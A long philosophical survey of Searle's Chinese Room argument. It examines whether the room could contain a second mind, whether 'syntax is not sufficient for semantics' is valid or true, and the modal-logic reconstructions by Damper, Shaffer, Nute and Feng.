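According to Maudlin, several of the comments printed with Searle's original 1980 paper already suggested that the room might contain a second mind. Robert Wilensky said that Searle had confused a system's experiences with those of whatever implements it. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher compared the room to cases of multiple personality. Marvin Minsky supposed that if one part of a divided mind merely did the "causal housekeeping" for the other, the two would have separate experiences, perhaps on different time scales.

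Cole used the comparison with multiple personality in 1984, and Ned Block used it in 1998. It fits the operator who has memorised everything, since two people would share one head, but it can mislead because rival personalities are usually thought of as taking turns. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy noted that Jekyll and Hyde seem to "time-share the body" in Stevenson's novel, whereas in Searle's case one personality interprets a program that specifies the other. The Chinese speaker, if there is one, therefore stops whenever the operator stops working.

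Maudlin thinks sensations make Searle's mistake easier to see. Suppose that, according to some theory, running a certain program always produces a toothache. If a man in a room ran the program by hand, by shuffling cards, nobody who held the theory would expect his own tooth to hurt. On the theory, his experiences come from the activity of his neurons and the toothache comes from the pattern of the card-shuffling, so there is no reason why the two should combine into one self. His report that his teeth feel fine therefore wouldn't refute the theory. Maudlin concludes that Searle has done nothing to exclude "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or two minds that exist at the same time and share nothing.

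The theory of toothaches may be crazy. It is hard to believe that a pain could exist because someone is moving cards about, and Maudlin doesn't ask anyone to believe it. He goes on to argue in the same paper that no computational theory of consciousness can be true.

Chalmers accepts that the room contains a second mind. In 1996 he described the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space", and said the organisation that produces the Chinese experiences is quite distinct from the one that produces the operator's. On this view the two minds share a location but depend on different patterns of cause and effect, somewhat as one telephone cable can carry two conversations without the people in one hearing the other.

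The computer scientist Donald Perlis drew on Maudlin's discussion in the 1992 debate. In his example, which resembles Turing's paper machine, a man following rules might produce brilliant chess without playing it in any interesting sense. Perlis says that Searle, by taking the operator's job, has put himself where he won't share in any mental life he creates. So the computational theory predicts the operator's ignorance.

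Harnad denies that any chess is being played, because chess needs a player and here "there is nobody home". In his view, there is only a series of symbols that we can interpret as chess. Perlis and Harnad therefore agree about the man but disagree about whether anyone else is there, which is the question the no-other-mind premise was supposed to settle.

### Reasons to think that the operator is alone

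The philosopher J. Christopher Maloney defended Searle, saying he saw no reason to count more than one mind in the room. He called the operator Marco and the supposed Chinese speaker Polo. The two would share one body, and only Marco ever learned to do anything there.

Cole discusses this defence in the second half of his paper. His general view of persons gives him an answer to the point about bodies, because if a mind isn't identical with the body or machine that realises it, one body could realise more than one mind. As for the point about learning, Marco did all the learning in the room, but he learned how to match shapes. If the Chinese answers mention a childhood by a river, Marco hasn't learned anything about that childhood, because he can't read the answers. Polo's supposed memories would have come from the database, so Polo wouldn't have had to learn them at all. Maloney could reasonably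 say that nobody who acquired a past in this odd way is a real person, but he would then be relying on a view about what persons are, not on the number of learners.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing. In 2002 he called it very implausible that a "disembodied 'understanding'" should accompany a person carrying out a program without affecting that person's consciousness. Most people probably share his reaction, but the understanding wouldn't be disembodied, since it would depend on the bodies of the people doing the work. We shouldn't expect those people to notice it either, just as the students in Mickevich's stadium didn't notice that they were translating Portuguese.

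Harnad appeals to what we know about the causes of divided minds. In his reply to the computer scientist Michael Dyer, he asks whether we usually think that memorising and manipulating meaningless symbols "gives birth to a second mind". In the debate with Perlis, he adds that multiple personality normally comes from things like childhood abuse, and never from learning a set of rules.

This is a sensible reason for doubt, since people have memorised very long texts in languages they didn't understand and no second person has appeared. But ordinary memorising gives us little evidence about someone who memorises a program that can hold an unrestricted conversation. Nobody has done that, and a recited text doesn't answer questions. Harnad himself grants that a second mind is logically possible, and says that his "no" to the question of whether anyone else understands is an intuitive judgement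 about plausibility.

Another of Harnad's arguments makes better use of the operator. Before Searle, he says, people could credit a computer with understanding and no one could show they were wrong, because no one can look into another mind. He calls Searle's thought experiment a "periscope" across that barrier, because Searle becomes an implementation of the same program and truthfully reports that he understands no Chinese.

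The periscope shows us only the operator's own mind. Perlis complained that Harnad assumed what he needed to prove when he asked whether anyone *else* in the room understood Chinese and answered no. The operator can't answer that question any better than we can. He hasn't noticed his own neurons, so his not having noticed another mind doesn't show that there isn't one.

Christian Kaernbach tried to settle the matter with an experiment published in 2005. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small number system in which adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing always gives another number in the same fixed set. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so participants who hadn't been told what the letters stood for were in much the same position as the operator. They started with the rules in a table and eventually learned them by heart, but didn't report any knowledge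 of what the rules meant.

That much agrees with Searle and with most of his critics. To look for a virtual mind, Kaernbach compared the pattern of the uninformed participants' reaction times with that of a control group who knew what the task was about. If the uninformed participants had hidden knowledge of the arithmetic, they might be slow and fast on the same problems as the control group. The two patterns were closely similar, but Kaernbach found no trace of hidden understanding. He attributed the similarity to memory load and to the way one response prepares people for the next, neither of which requires any grasp of meaning.

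The test was ingenious, but it need not worry a defender of virtual minds. The rules of a small number system are nothing like a program with memories and opinions, and no one had claimed that they would create a person. The experiment also looked for hidden knowledge in the participants' own responses, so it is better evidence about whether an operator can understand something without realising it than about whether another mind is present.

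### What if the program isn't running?

The computer scientist Patrick Hayes offered a defense of Strong AI that is compatible with the room containing no other mind. He argued that a man who consciously follows rules is only simulating a machine that would run the program, not running it himself. A programmer does the same when working through code with pencil and paper to find a mistake. The man reads the instructions, decides to obey them, and can stop whenever he likes, whereas in a real computer the program causes the circuits to change state and nothing reads the instructions.

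Hayes allowed that the rules might become so automatic that the operator really was running the program. But he thought the operator would then go into a kind of trance, and it would be natural to say that another personality had taken over. As a test, he proposed asking the operator in English, "How's it going?" while the Chinese answer is being produced. If the operator asks for quiet because the rules are hard to keep track of, the program was never running.

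Block disagreed, holding that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that follows them, and that no trance is necessary. An interruption would show that the mechanism was unreliable, not that there had been no mechanism. Harnad accused Hayes of disqualifying the witness until he fell asleep, then attributing to him whatever Hayes had wanted to from the start.

Harnad's complaint is fair if Hayes excludes the operator only because the operator is conscious and can contradict him. But Hayes has another reason, that a theory meant to explain how a mind can arise from mere mechanism shouldn't use a mind as one of the parts. Searle's target also included people who said that any system at all could run the program, and they can't exclude the operator in this way. Against Hayes, however, the no-other-mind premise doesn't help Searle. The operator may well be the only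 mind in the room, but on Hayes's view nobody there is running the program, so the absence of another mind doesn't show that running it fails to produce one.

### Can the premise be defended on its own?

Economy makes it reasonable not to believe that there is a second mind in the room, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The program explains every Chinese answer without a second mind, and we shouldn't suppose things that we don't need. But a sufficiently good neuroscientist could explain every word that a Chinese speaker says by describing her neurons, and this wouldn't show that she has no mind. We have other reasons to believe that she has one, such as her likeness to ourselves, and we have no such reasons in the case of the room.

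The missing premise is that there is no second mind in the room, which is a stronger claim than that we have no reason to believe in one. A lack of evidence for something sometimes justifies denying that it exists. If there were unicorns, we would expect to find their hoofprints or bones, and nobody has. But if there were a second mind in the room that understood Chinese, we would expect to find sensible answers in Chinese, and we do. Searle can reply that a program could produce the answers without any mind, and he may be right. That would make the answers poor evidence for a second mind, but not evidence against one.

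A general argument that programs can't create minds would support the premise much better. Penrose has one based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, but Chalmers and others dispute his argument. Maudlin has another, about a machine he calls Olympia.

He starts with a computer that runs a program supposed to produce a conscious experience and stores its data in a row of water troughs, each full or empty. For one run, he records which troughs the machine visits and what it does to them. He then builds a simple arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying the same troughs in the same order. The arm isn't computing anything of interest, since it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

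Maudlin next attaches copies of the original computer, each jammed by a block of wood. If any trough held something unexpected, a float would move, pull out a block and start one of the copies. The device now counts as running the program, because it would respond correctly to any data. But on this run nothing unexpected happens, and the copies never move. Maudlin assumes that idle machinery can't affect whether there is any experience at that moment. So attaching the machinery can't change whether the arm produces the experience. According to the computational theory, however, the arm must produce the experience with the machinery attached and can't produce it without. This contradicts his assumption, so he gives up the theory.

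A computationalist can instead reject the assumption about idle machinery, and anyone who separates understanding from consciousness can say that the argument covers only consciousness. But the argument has the form Searle needs, because it gives a reason to think that running a program doesn't by itself produce a conscious mind, without assuming that the Chinese Room contains only one conscious mind.

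This argument also doesn't need the operator's report that he knows no Chinese. Someone who accepted an argument like this and extended it to understanding could conclude directly that no program is sufficient for understanding. The no-other-mind premise would then be well supported for minds created by programs.

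## Whether "syntax is not sufficient for semantics" closes the gap

Searle thought he had a direct argument of this kind. By 1984 he was giving it alongside the story of the room, and in *Scientific American* in 1990 Searle set it out as three axioms and a conclusion:

- Axiom 1: Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax "by itself" is not sufficient for semantics, nor is it constitutive of semantics.
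- Conclusion: Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

Syntax is sufficient for semantics if having syntax guarantees having semantics. It is constitutive of semantics if having semantics consists in having syntax. Whatever is constitutive of something is also sufficient for it, so if syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, it can't be constitutive of it either. We therefore only need to consider sufficiency.

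Neither the operator nor the room appears in this derivation. If it works, it doesn't matter who else might be in there.

### Syntax and semantics

The syntax of a set of symbols is the set of rules for combining and rearranging them according to their shapes. Their semantics is what they mean. Take the rule:

From A ∗ B, write B ∗ A.

Anyone can follow this rule without knowing what the letters or the star stand for. Suppose the letters stand for people. If the star means "is married to", the rule leads from truths to truths, because if Anna is married to Ben, Ben is married to Anna. If the star means "is taller than", the rule leads from truths to falsehoods. If the star means nothing at all, the rule is just as easy to follow, and the syntax is the same in all three cases.

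When Searle calls programs formal, he means that they consist entirely of rules like the one telling an early Turing machine to print a 0, move one square along the tape and erase a 1. The symbols can stand for anything the programmer likes. But a thought about the last election is about that election, not about whatever somebody chooses. Few people dispute this second axiom, although Searle mentions critics who say that brains also contain only syntax and that meaning is an illusion.

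### Is the derivation valid?

On the most natural reading, axiom 3 means that some things have syntax but no meaning. This is certainly true, but it doesn't help Searle. Being a whole number isn't sufficient for being even, but being a particular kind of whole number, a multiple of four, is sufficient. Similarly, syntax in general might not be sufficient for meaning even though some kind of syntax is, and the right programs might have that kind.

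Hauser makes this criticism in symbols. Write P(x) for "x is a program of the right kind", F(x) for "x is formal", S(x) for "x has semantics" and M(x) for "x is a mind". The derivation is then:

1. ∀x (P(x) → F(x))
2. ∀x (M(x) → S(x))
3. ¬∀x (F(x) → S(x))
4. So ¬∀x (P(x) → M(x))

Line 3 is true if even one formal thing lacks meaning, and Hauser's example is the uninterpreted systems that logic teachers write on the board. Those systems aren't programs of the right kind. The argument is invalid because line 3 could be true even if every program of the right kind had meaning and was a mind.

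We could strengthen line 3 to "nothing formal has semantics" and strengthen the conclusion to match. The argument would then be valid, but the new premise would be false, as Hauser points out, because the sentences on a printed page have both syntax and semantics.

Searle's phrase "by itself" suggests a better repair. He means that running a program is *nothing but* a matter of syntax, and that *no* syntax is sufficient for semantics, however elaborate it is. Hauser expresses this by talking about properties instead of things. (He also adds the word "necessarily", which raises separate questions.) Let P, M and S now be the properties of running a program of the right kind, having a mind and having semantics. The argument becomes:

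1. P is a purely syntactic property.
2. M is sufficient for S.
3. No purely syntactic property is sufficient for S.
4. So P is not sufficient for S. This follows from lines 1 and 3.
5. So P is not sufficient for M. If it were, then by line 2 it would be sufficient for S, which contradicts line 4.

This argument is valid, and the number example no longer counts against it, because it is false that *no* property of whole numbers is sufficient for being even.

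The repaired version still leaves unclear who or what has the semantics. Taken literally, line 4 means only that whatever runs the program need not have meaningful states. A believer in virtual persons could accept that and say that running the program gives meaningful states to somebody else. To exclude this, Searle needs line 3 to mean that no syntactic property guarantees that *anything* comes to have contents. He can read it that way, but this is a much stronger claim than the one about symbols on a blackboard.

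Searle also tried to extend his argument beyond programs by adding a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He inferred that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. This doesn't show that computers can't think, though readers may conclude that it does because a computer obviously lacks many of a brain's powers. Hauser replies that you might as well argue that dynamite can't kill anyone because it is less powerful than an atomic bomb, which can. The inference fails if "equivalent" means equivalent in all respects, and it is trivially valid if the word means only "also able to cause minds". The second reading leaves open whether computers have that power, which is what people disagree about.

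### Is running a program nothing but syntax?

Hauser accepts that the repaired derivation is valid but rejects its first premise. Nobody thinks that a program stored on a disk understands Chinese, since Strong AI is about running programs. But a stored program and a running one have the same syntax, just as "Ed ate" is the same sentence in two different typefaces. Running a program is therefore not a purely syntactic property, and the first premise is false. Hauser concludes that Searle's derivation is either invalid or has a false first axiom.

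The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parody by Chalmers that makes a similar point. Recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to assume that what is true of a recipe on paper is also true of baking from it. According to Damper, Haugeland likewise held that a real program must have a syntax, be open to interpretation by people, and be something a physical device can carry out. It must therefore have the right causal powers, and Haugeland thought that "the only point of contention is what the right causal powers are".

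Searle has a reply to the cake analogy. A cake is crumbly because of its flour and butter, and a recipe specifies those ingredients. According to Strong AI, a program needs no particular materials and would produce a mind even in a machine made of beer cans. So on this view, the only relevant thing that running a program could add to its syntax is that each step causes the next. Searle grants that symbols have this much causal power "when the machine is running", but thinks it plainly isn't enough for meaning.

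This reply saves the first axiom by strengthening the third. Searle must now claim that no syntax is sufficient for semantics, even when a machine is carrying it out. The symbols on the logic teacher's board don't do anything, so they are poor evidence for this claim.

A more sympathetic critic thinks the derivation nearly works. Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, takes axiom 3 to mean that no amount of relating symbols *to one another* guarantees that any of them is about anything. He supports it with two examples that don't involve the Chinese Room:

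- Someone could learn all the rules of Russian grammar, with labels such as "type A symbol" in place of "noun", and not know what a single word meant. For all they could tell, their teacher had made up a meaningless system. This shows that *knowing* the syntax isn't enough for *knowing* the meaning.
- In elementary logic, the letter F can stand for "is a fish" in one exercise and "is French" in the next, while the rules stay exactly the same. Here the meaning itself changes and the syntax doesn't, so the point isn't only about what people know.

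Melnyk finds the third axiom very plausible on this basis. He objects to the first because it depends on a particular account of what it takes to run a program. On that account, a machine runs a program if and only if we can match the machine's states one to one with the program's states, so that the machine moves between its states as the program requires and would do so in other circumstances too. Searle thought this account so easy to satisfy that even the wall behind him counted as running the WordStar word processor, since some pattern among its molecules would match.

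Melnyk thinks the wall example gives us reason to want a stricter account of what it takes to run a program. He suggests that we could make sense of a wall running WordStar if someone connected it to a keyboard and a printer. So perhaps a machine runs certain programs only if things in the outside world cause some of its states in the right way. For example, a program might require a particular input state to be one that red objects produce. Running such a program would involve more than relating symbols to one another, so axiom 3, as Melnyk reads it, wouldn't apply.

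This seems a strained way to use the word "program". If someone moved the software from a robot that sees red objects to a machine in a dark cupboard, most programmers would say that the same program was running with useless input. Searle would add that anyone whose theory needs the red objects has given up the claim that the program is enough. But Melnyk doesn't have to show that his own account is right, because he argues only that Searle's conclusion depends on the other, undemanding account and that Searle never defends it. He also concedes that anyone who combines Strong AI with the undemanding account is mistaken. If that is right, Searle has refuted at least one version of Strong AI, though the refutation doesn't depend on the operator.

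### If the room supports the third axiom

Searle introduces axiom 3 as "the point that the Chinese room demonstrated", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that the thought experiment is meant to support it. In one way the room supports the axiom better than Russian grammar does, because somebody in the room is running a program. The operator has all the syntax and still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

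At most, this shows that running a program doesn't guarantee that the one who runs it knows what the symbols mean. Axiom 3 has to make the stronger claim that running a program doesn't guarantee that *anything* has contents. To get from the first claim to the second, Searle must rule out that the system or any virtual person has contents, and for that he needs the part-of principle, the no-other-mind premise or something like them. The derivation therefore still has a gap, but it is now between the claim about the operator and axiom 3 rather than between that claim and the conclusion.

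Hauser also notes that if the room really shows that programs aren't sufficient for semantics, we need only add that minds have semantics for Searle's conclusion to follow, so Axioms 1 and 3 are unnecessary. He suspects that people find the whole case convincing because the room and the derivation hide each other's faults. The room fills the logical gap in the derivation because its operator carries out a program, not just any formal thing. Axiom 3 makes the verdict on the room look less open to dispute than it is.

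### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply printed next to Searle's article in *Scientific American*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also doubt that traditional programs will ever produce a thinking machine, because they had done badly at things that brains do quickly and easily, such as recognising objects. But they deny that Searle knows axiom 3 to be true. They think it carries "90 percent of the weight" of a conclusion almost identical to it, and that it begs the question against researchers investigating whether the right arrangement of symbols can produce a mind.

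To show how such an axiom can mislead, they construct a parallel argument:

- Electricity and magnetism are forces.
- The essential property of light is luminance.
- Forces alone are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
- So electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

They imagine someone putting this argument to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell in the 1860s, soon after he suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The objector supports the third line with an experiment in which a man stands in a dark room and moves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, so there should be light, but the room stays pitch dark.

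The conclusion is false, because light does consist of electromagnetic waves. The man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce visible waves. Maxwell could rightly insist that the room is full of very feeble light, but the Churchlands expect that his audience would have laughed at him. He could only reply that the third line was false, that the dark room proved nothing either way, and that people should go on comparing how light and electromagnetic waves behave. The Churchlands recommend the same response to Searle.

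The example of the multiples of four shows that the derivation is invalid on a weak reading. The argument about light can be valid, if we read it as strongly as we read Searle's, but it has a false premise that looked obvious and that a vivid demonstration seemed to support. The Churchlands also mention real cases. Bishop Berkeley couldn't see how waves in the air could amount to sound, and Blake and Goethe thought it inconceivable that small particles could amount to light.

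None of this shows that axiom 3 is false. Some things people find inconceivable, such as a four-sided triangle, really are impossible. The charge of begging the question is also a little hasty, since a premise can be close to the conclusion and still have independent support, as Melnyk's examples show. But those examples don't involve running programs, and the dark room is a good reason not to rely on our intuitions about the Chinese Room.

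Searle replied that the two cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that physicists could discover. Symbols such as 0 and 1 have no physical effects of their own, and we already know everything relevant about them. If the Churchlands mean syntax in the abstract, it can't cause anything. If they mean the physics of the machine, it might cause a mind, but then the material matters, and according to Strong AI it doesn't.

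Strong AI can be the view that the pattern in which a machine's states cause one another is enough. This pattern isn't an abstract object, because it exists only when some machine is running, and it isn't a particular material, because different materials can have it. Searle finds this view incredible, but his dilemma doesn't exclude it. Knowing all about 0s and 1s doesn't help his argument much either. The Churchlands' main complaint is that we know very little about what meaning is, just as Maxwell's contemporaries had something to learn about light as well as electricity.

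### If the third axiom is a logical truth

Searle also answered the charge of begging the question by saying he had argued little for his claim about symbols because "I take it as a logical truth".

In this passage, Searle defends the claim that meaningless symbols aren't *identical* to mental contents. That may well be true by definition, but the derivation needs the claim that syntax isn't *sufficient* for mental contents. Being square isn't the same as having four sides, yet it is sufficient for having four sides, so Searle can't use the obviousness of the first claim to establish the second. He often puts the two claims together, as when he writes in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the Chinese Room argument rests on a "simple logical truth" covering both.

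He does give an argument that bears on the second. Suppose real Chinese thinking is going on in the room, and the operator decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess. A woman looking in through the window finds she can read them as predictions about the stock market. Searle asks, "Which semantics is the system giving off now?" He thinks nothing in the symbols could settle this, since there is no limit to the ways people can interpret them.

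The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem gives him some support. It implies that any consistent set of sentences in elementary logic can be interpreted as being about whole numbers, whatever it was originally about. If meaning depended only on how sentences relate to one another, it would be hard to say why a theory of hamburgers was about hamburgers rather than numbers. Anyone who thinks the program is enough needs to answer this difficulty.

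Still, Searle hasn't derived a contradiction from the idea that the room is thinking in Chinese. Someone who believes it is can say that its thoughts are about hamburgers whatever game the operator is playing, just as a woman's remarks about hamburgers keep their meaning if an eavesdropper treats them as chess moves in a secret code. Hauser adds that the problem affects people as much as computers. Philosophers such as Quine and Putnam used this type of argument to question whether anything determines what *human* words refer to. In practice, nobody doubts that "cherry" refers to cherries, whether the word is in a cherry farmer's spreadsheet or in the farmer's speech, though in theory we can raise the same doubts about both. So Searle needs to explain what gives the farmer's thoughts their meaning and show that a running program can't have it.

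If axiom 3 is a logical truth, the room isn't needed to prove it. Searle sometimes accepts this. In a 1988 passage that Hauser quotes, Searle describes the story as a reminder of a conceptual truth that "we knew all along". Using a story that way is legitimate, and the axiom could still be a logical truth even though some people deny it, since people make mistakes in logic.

But a reminder helps only those who already accept the axiom, at least on reflection, and some of Searle's critics don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rapaport has argued for many years that understanding *is* a special kind of syntactic structure, in which words are linked to concepts that are also represented by symbols. On this kind of theory, a machine's symbol for a kiwi might get its meaning from its links to the symbols for "bird" and "flightless". Searle can object that such links only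 lead from one meaningless symbol to another. Rapaport denies this, so Searle needs an argument for it, and the room provides one only if the operator's ignorance is evidence about more than the operator.

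## Versions stated in terms of possibility and necessity

Suppose every coin in Anna's pocket is a euro. Being in her pocket still isn't sufficient for being a euro, because she could put a Swiss franc in there. One thing is sufficient for another only if there *couldn't* be an exception. So Searle can argue that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics by describing a room that nobody has built.

Philosophers make this more exact using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. □p ("necessarily p") means that p is true in every possible world, and ◇p ("possibly p") means that p is true in at least one.

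Let SY mean that a suitably rich system of syntax is in operation, and SE that meaning arises from it. Then the two sides disagree as follows:

- Syntax is sufficient for semantics: □(SY → SE). Every world with the syntax also has the meaning.
- Syntax is not sufficient for semantics: ◇(SY ∧ ¬SE). At least one world has the syntax without the meaning.

Melnyk states Strong AI as a claim about necessity. In his example, Strong AI holds that there is some program such that, in every possible world, anything that runs it is thinking about Vienna. One exception in any possible world, however peculiar, would refute the claim about that program. Searle's task therefore looks easy, and several philosophers have rewritten his argument to show how he might do it.

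### Damper's five lines

In 2006 Damper put the Chinese Room in the form of a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it. He used a pattern that the philosopher Roy Sorensen had devised for thought experiments that aim to destroy a theory. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, set out its five lines:

1. S: Strong AI is true.
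2. S → □I: if Strong AI is true, then I is necessarily true.
3. (I ∧ C) □→ W: if I and C were both true, W would be true.
4. ¬◇W: W is impossible.
5. ◇C: C is possible.

Here C is the story in which Searle runs the program by hand and answers as well as a native speaker, and W is the claim that Searle understands Chinese. Mulder and Muller report that Damper took I to be the implementation of the Chinese program. Line 2, read literally, would then mean that if Strong AI is true, the program is running in every possible world, which nobody believes. The pattern makes better sense if I is the claim that whoever runs the program thereby understands Chinese.

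The absurdity is supposed to arise like this. Lines 1 and 2 give □I, so I is true in every world, including the one in which Searle runs the program. By line 3, he would understand Chinese there. But line 4 rules that out, so we have to reject one of the five lines, and Searle rejects the first.

Mulder and Muller prove that all five lines could be true together. On David Lewis's standard account, a statement such as "if it were raining, the streets would be wet" is about the worlds most like ours in which it is raining. If no world where the first part is true is similar enough to ours to count, the whole statement is true by default. Line 3 could be true by default, in which case it wouldn't follow that W is possible. Mulder and Muller therefore add the premise that if something is possible, and W would be true if it were the case, then W is possible too. They find this premise plausible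 and can't imagine anyone basing a position on denying it.

If we read I as suggested above, the argument doesn't need the extra premise. If whoever runs the program understands Chinese, and Searle runs it, it follows logically that he understands Chinese, so we don't need to ask which worlds are most like ours.

Line 4 is a bigger problem. W must mean that Searle understands Chinese through running the program, since he could have learned Chinese in a class. Even on that reading, line 4 rules this out in *every* possible world, while the story describes only one case in which it doesn't happen. Searle can replace lines 4 and 5 with the weaker claim that he could run the program without coming to understand Chinese, or ◇(C ∧ ¬W). This is incompatible with □I, so his reductio still works.

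This leaves the earlier counterexample argument, with its "could" written as a symbol. It refutes the same thesis, that whatever runs the program understands. People who think only that the program produces understanding in *something* will reject line 2, because their view doesn't imply that I is true.

### Shaffer's bridging premise

Shaffer leaves Strong AI out of the premises and argues directly for the insufficiency of syntax:

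1. The operator knows no Chinese.
2. The operator knows English.
3. The operator receives sets of written Chinese strings.
4. The operator receives formal instructions in English that correlate pairs of these sets.
5. The operator receives formal instructions in English to hand out a particular string when given another.
6. The operator's skill at handling the strings is indistinguishable, in behaviour, from that of a fully competent speaker of Chinese.
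7. If lines 1–6 could all be true together, syntax does not suffice for mental content.
8. Lines 1–6 could all be true together.
9. So syntax does not suffice for mental content.

Shaffer says nobody can object to the first six lines one at a time, since they are part of the story. He compares them to the paradox of the barber who shaves all and only the men in his village who don't shave themselves. A storyteller may stipulate each detail about the barber, but no such man could exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't. Line 8 is therefore a real premise. Restrepo, who thinks an operator who did all this would understand Chinese, should reject it.

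Most of Searle's critics would accept line 8 and object to line 7. To show what it involves, Shaffer considers a weaker premise:

- 7′: If lines 1–6 could all be true together, the operator lacks a native speaker's mental states.

There is no actual operator, so this has to be about the operator in the possible situation that the first six lines describe. Together with line 8, it yields only a conclusion about that one person, which Shaffer calls "a far cry" from what Searle needs. To get the general conclusion, we have to add a premise that he labels SM:

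- SM: If the operator lacks a native speaker's mental states, syntax does not suffice for mental content.

SM is the bare bridging premise that if the operator doesn't understand, the conclusion is true. Unlike the part-of principle and the no-other-mind premise, it gives no reason why the operator's ignorance might matter for the rest of the room.

Shaffer claims that 7′ and SM are together equivalent to 7, but the entailment holds only from 7′ and SM to 7. Let J stand for "lines 1–6 could all be true together", L for "the operator lacks a native speaker's mental states" and N for "syntax does not suffice for mental content". Then 7′ is J → L, SM is L → N, and 7 is J → N. 7′ and SM entail 7 because J leads to L, which leads to N.

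But the third doesn't entail the first two. Suppose the referee will cancel the match if it rains, because of the lightning. Even if rain always makes the pitch muddy, it doesn't follow that the referee will cancel the match if the pitch is muddy. Likewise, 7 is true and SM is false if the story is impossible, the operator lacks a native speaker's mental states, and syntax is sufficient.

The mistake does little harm to Shaffer's case, because he accepts line 8. Given J, N follows from 7, and in this kind of logic an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is. So anyone who accepts 7 and 8 has to accept SM, and if SM is false, so is 7. But they may have accepted N for reasons that don't involve the operator, such as Melnyk's examples of Russian grammar and the letters of elementary logic. For them, SM is a harmless consequence of what they already believe, and only an argument that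 starts from the operator depends on it.

### A world where meaning emerges

Shaffer observes that Searle gives no argument for SM, which is Copeland's complaint in a new form. He also tries to show that SM is false by describing a possible world, w₁.

World w₁ is just like ours except that its laws of nature permit one additional emergent property. An emergent property is one that a whole has because of how its parts work together, though none of the parts has it; Shaffer's examples from our world include liquidity. In w₁, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The operator there follows the rules but understands no Chinese, because the system of syntax isn't rich enough. Shaffer says the operator would understand with a richer one. So in w₁ the story is possible and the operator lacks a native speaker's mental states, yet the right kind of syntax is sufficient for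 mental content. Shaffer sees no contradiction in this, and adds in a note that w₁ may be the actual world.

He thinks that defenders of AI therefore needn't claim that either the operator or the room understands Chinese. They need only the weaker claim that syntax *might* be sufficient for semantics. Searle could repair his argument only by showing that it is impossible for semantics to emerge from syntax.

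A counterexample in which the operator's syntax is too poor to produce meaning is odd, because according to line 6 the operator is already as skilled as a competent speaker. If that much syntax isn't enough, Searle would ask what a richer program for Chinese would add, since it couldn't give better answers. Shaffer could reply that two programs can give the same answers by different procedures, and that meaning depends on the procedure. Or he could say that the understanding in w₁ belongs to the room, as he allows in a note.

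A more serious problem is Shaffer's reading of line 7. He writes that Searle is committed to there being no possible world in which 1–6 are true and the operator knows Chinese. Taken literally, this is trivial, because by line 1 the operator knows no Chinese. Shaffer evidently reads line 7 as the claim that meaning *cannot* arise from syntax in any possible world. In that case w₁ would refute it, but "not sufficient" may not mean that.

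### One world or all of them

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the premise's modal scope, meaning how much of the premise "possibly" or "necessarily" covers. According to Shuyi Feng's Chinese-language paper, Feng (2020), *模态版中文屋论证研究* ("On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument"), Nute points out that "syntax is not sufficient for semantics" means that semantics doesn't *always* arise from syntax, while Shaffer treats it as meaning that semantics *never* does. Similarly, finding a patient who felt better after taking an aspirin doesn't refute the claim that taking one isn't sufficient to cure a headache.

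Searle therefore needs only one world with syntax and no semantics. He can concede w₁, and any number of worlds like it, to Shaffer.

Feng agrees that Shaffer misread the premise but doesn't think that this settles whether the premise is true. Nute gives no independent reason to believe it, and Feng finds a way of understanding w₁ on which it would refute Searle after all. Suppose that in w₁ syntax doesn't merely happen to come with meaning, but is *sufficient* for it in the full sense. Then □(SY → SE) is true in w₁, and since w₁ is a possible world, we have

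◇□(SY → SE)

In the modal logic S5, which philosophers often use for this kind of possibility, ◇□p (possibly, necessarily p) entails □p (necessarily p). This is because every world in S5 is possible relative to every other. If p is necessary at some world w₁, then p holds in every world possible relative to w₁, which means every world, including ours. So if syntax is *possibly necessarily* accompanied by meaning, it is necessarily accompanied by meaning, and Searle is wrong. A single world where syntax is necessarily accompanied by meaning would also be enough for Shaffer's argument.

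Feng doesn't accept this argument, because Shaffer hasn't shown that w₁, understood in this way, is possible. Shaffer asks us to consider w₁ and says that it contains no contradiction, but a supposition can contain a contradiction that we fail to find. Feng's example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved or disproved when Feng was writing. We can suppose that it is true as easily as that it is false, and we find no contradiction either way. But one of these suppositions is impossible, since arithmetic is the same in every possible world.

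Feng also argues that Shaffer *couldn't* support his claim that w₁ is possible. Shaffer treats anything free of contradiction as possible. By the S5 step, □(SY → SE) is possible only if it is true, so if it is false, it must contain a hidden contradiction. To know that it contains none, we would have to know that it is true. Anyone who knew that could refute Searle directly, without w₁.

This seems slightly too strong, since we can have some reason to think a claim is consistent without being able to prove that it is. Mathematicians had evidence for Goldbach's conjecture from the many even numbers they had checked. But that was evidence that the conjecture was true, and Shaffer has nothing comparable. Feng notices the same pattern in an argument for the existence of God. It starts from the premise that a perfect being *possibly* exists *necessarily* and concludes that one exists. An atheist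 can start from the premise that possibly no perfect being exists and conclude that no perfect being exists necessarily. Both premises sound modest, but they can't both be true.

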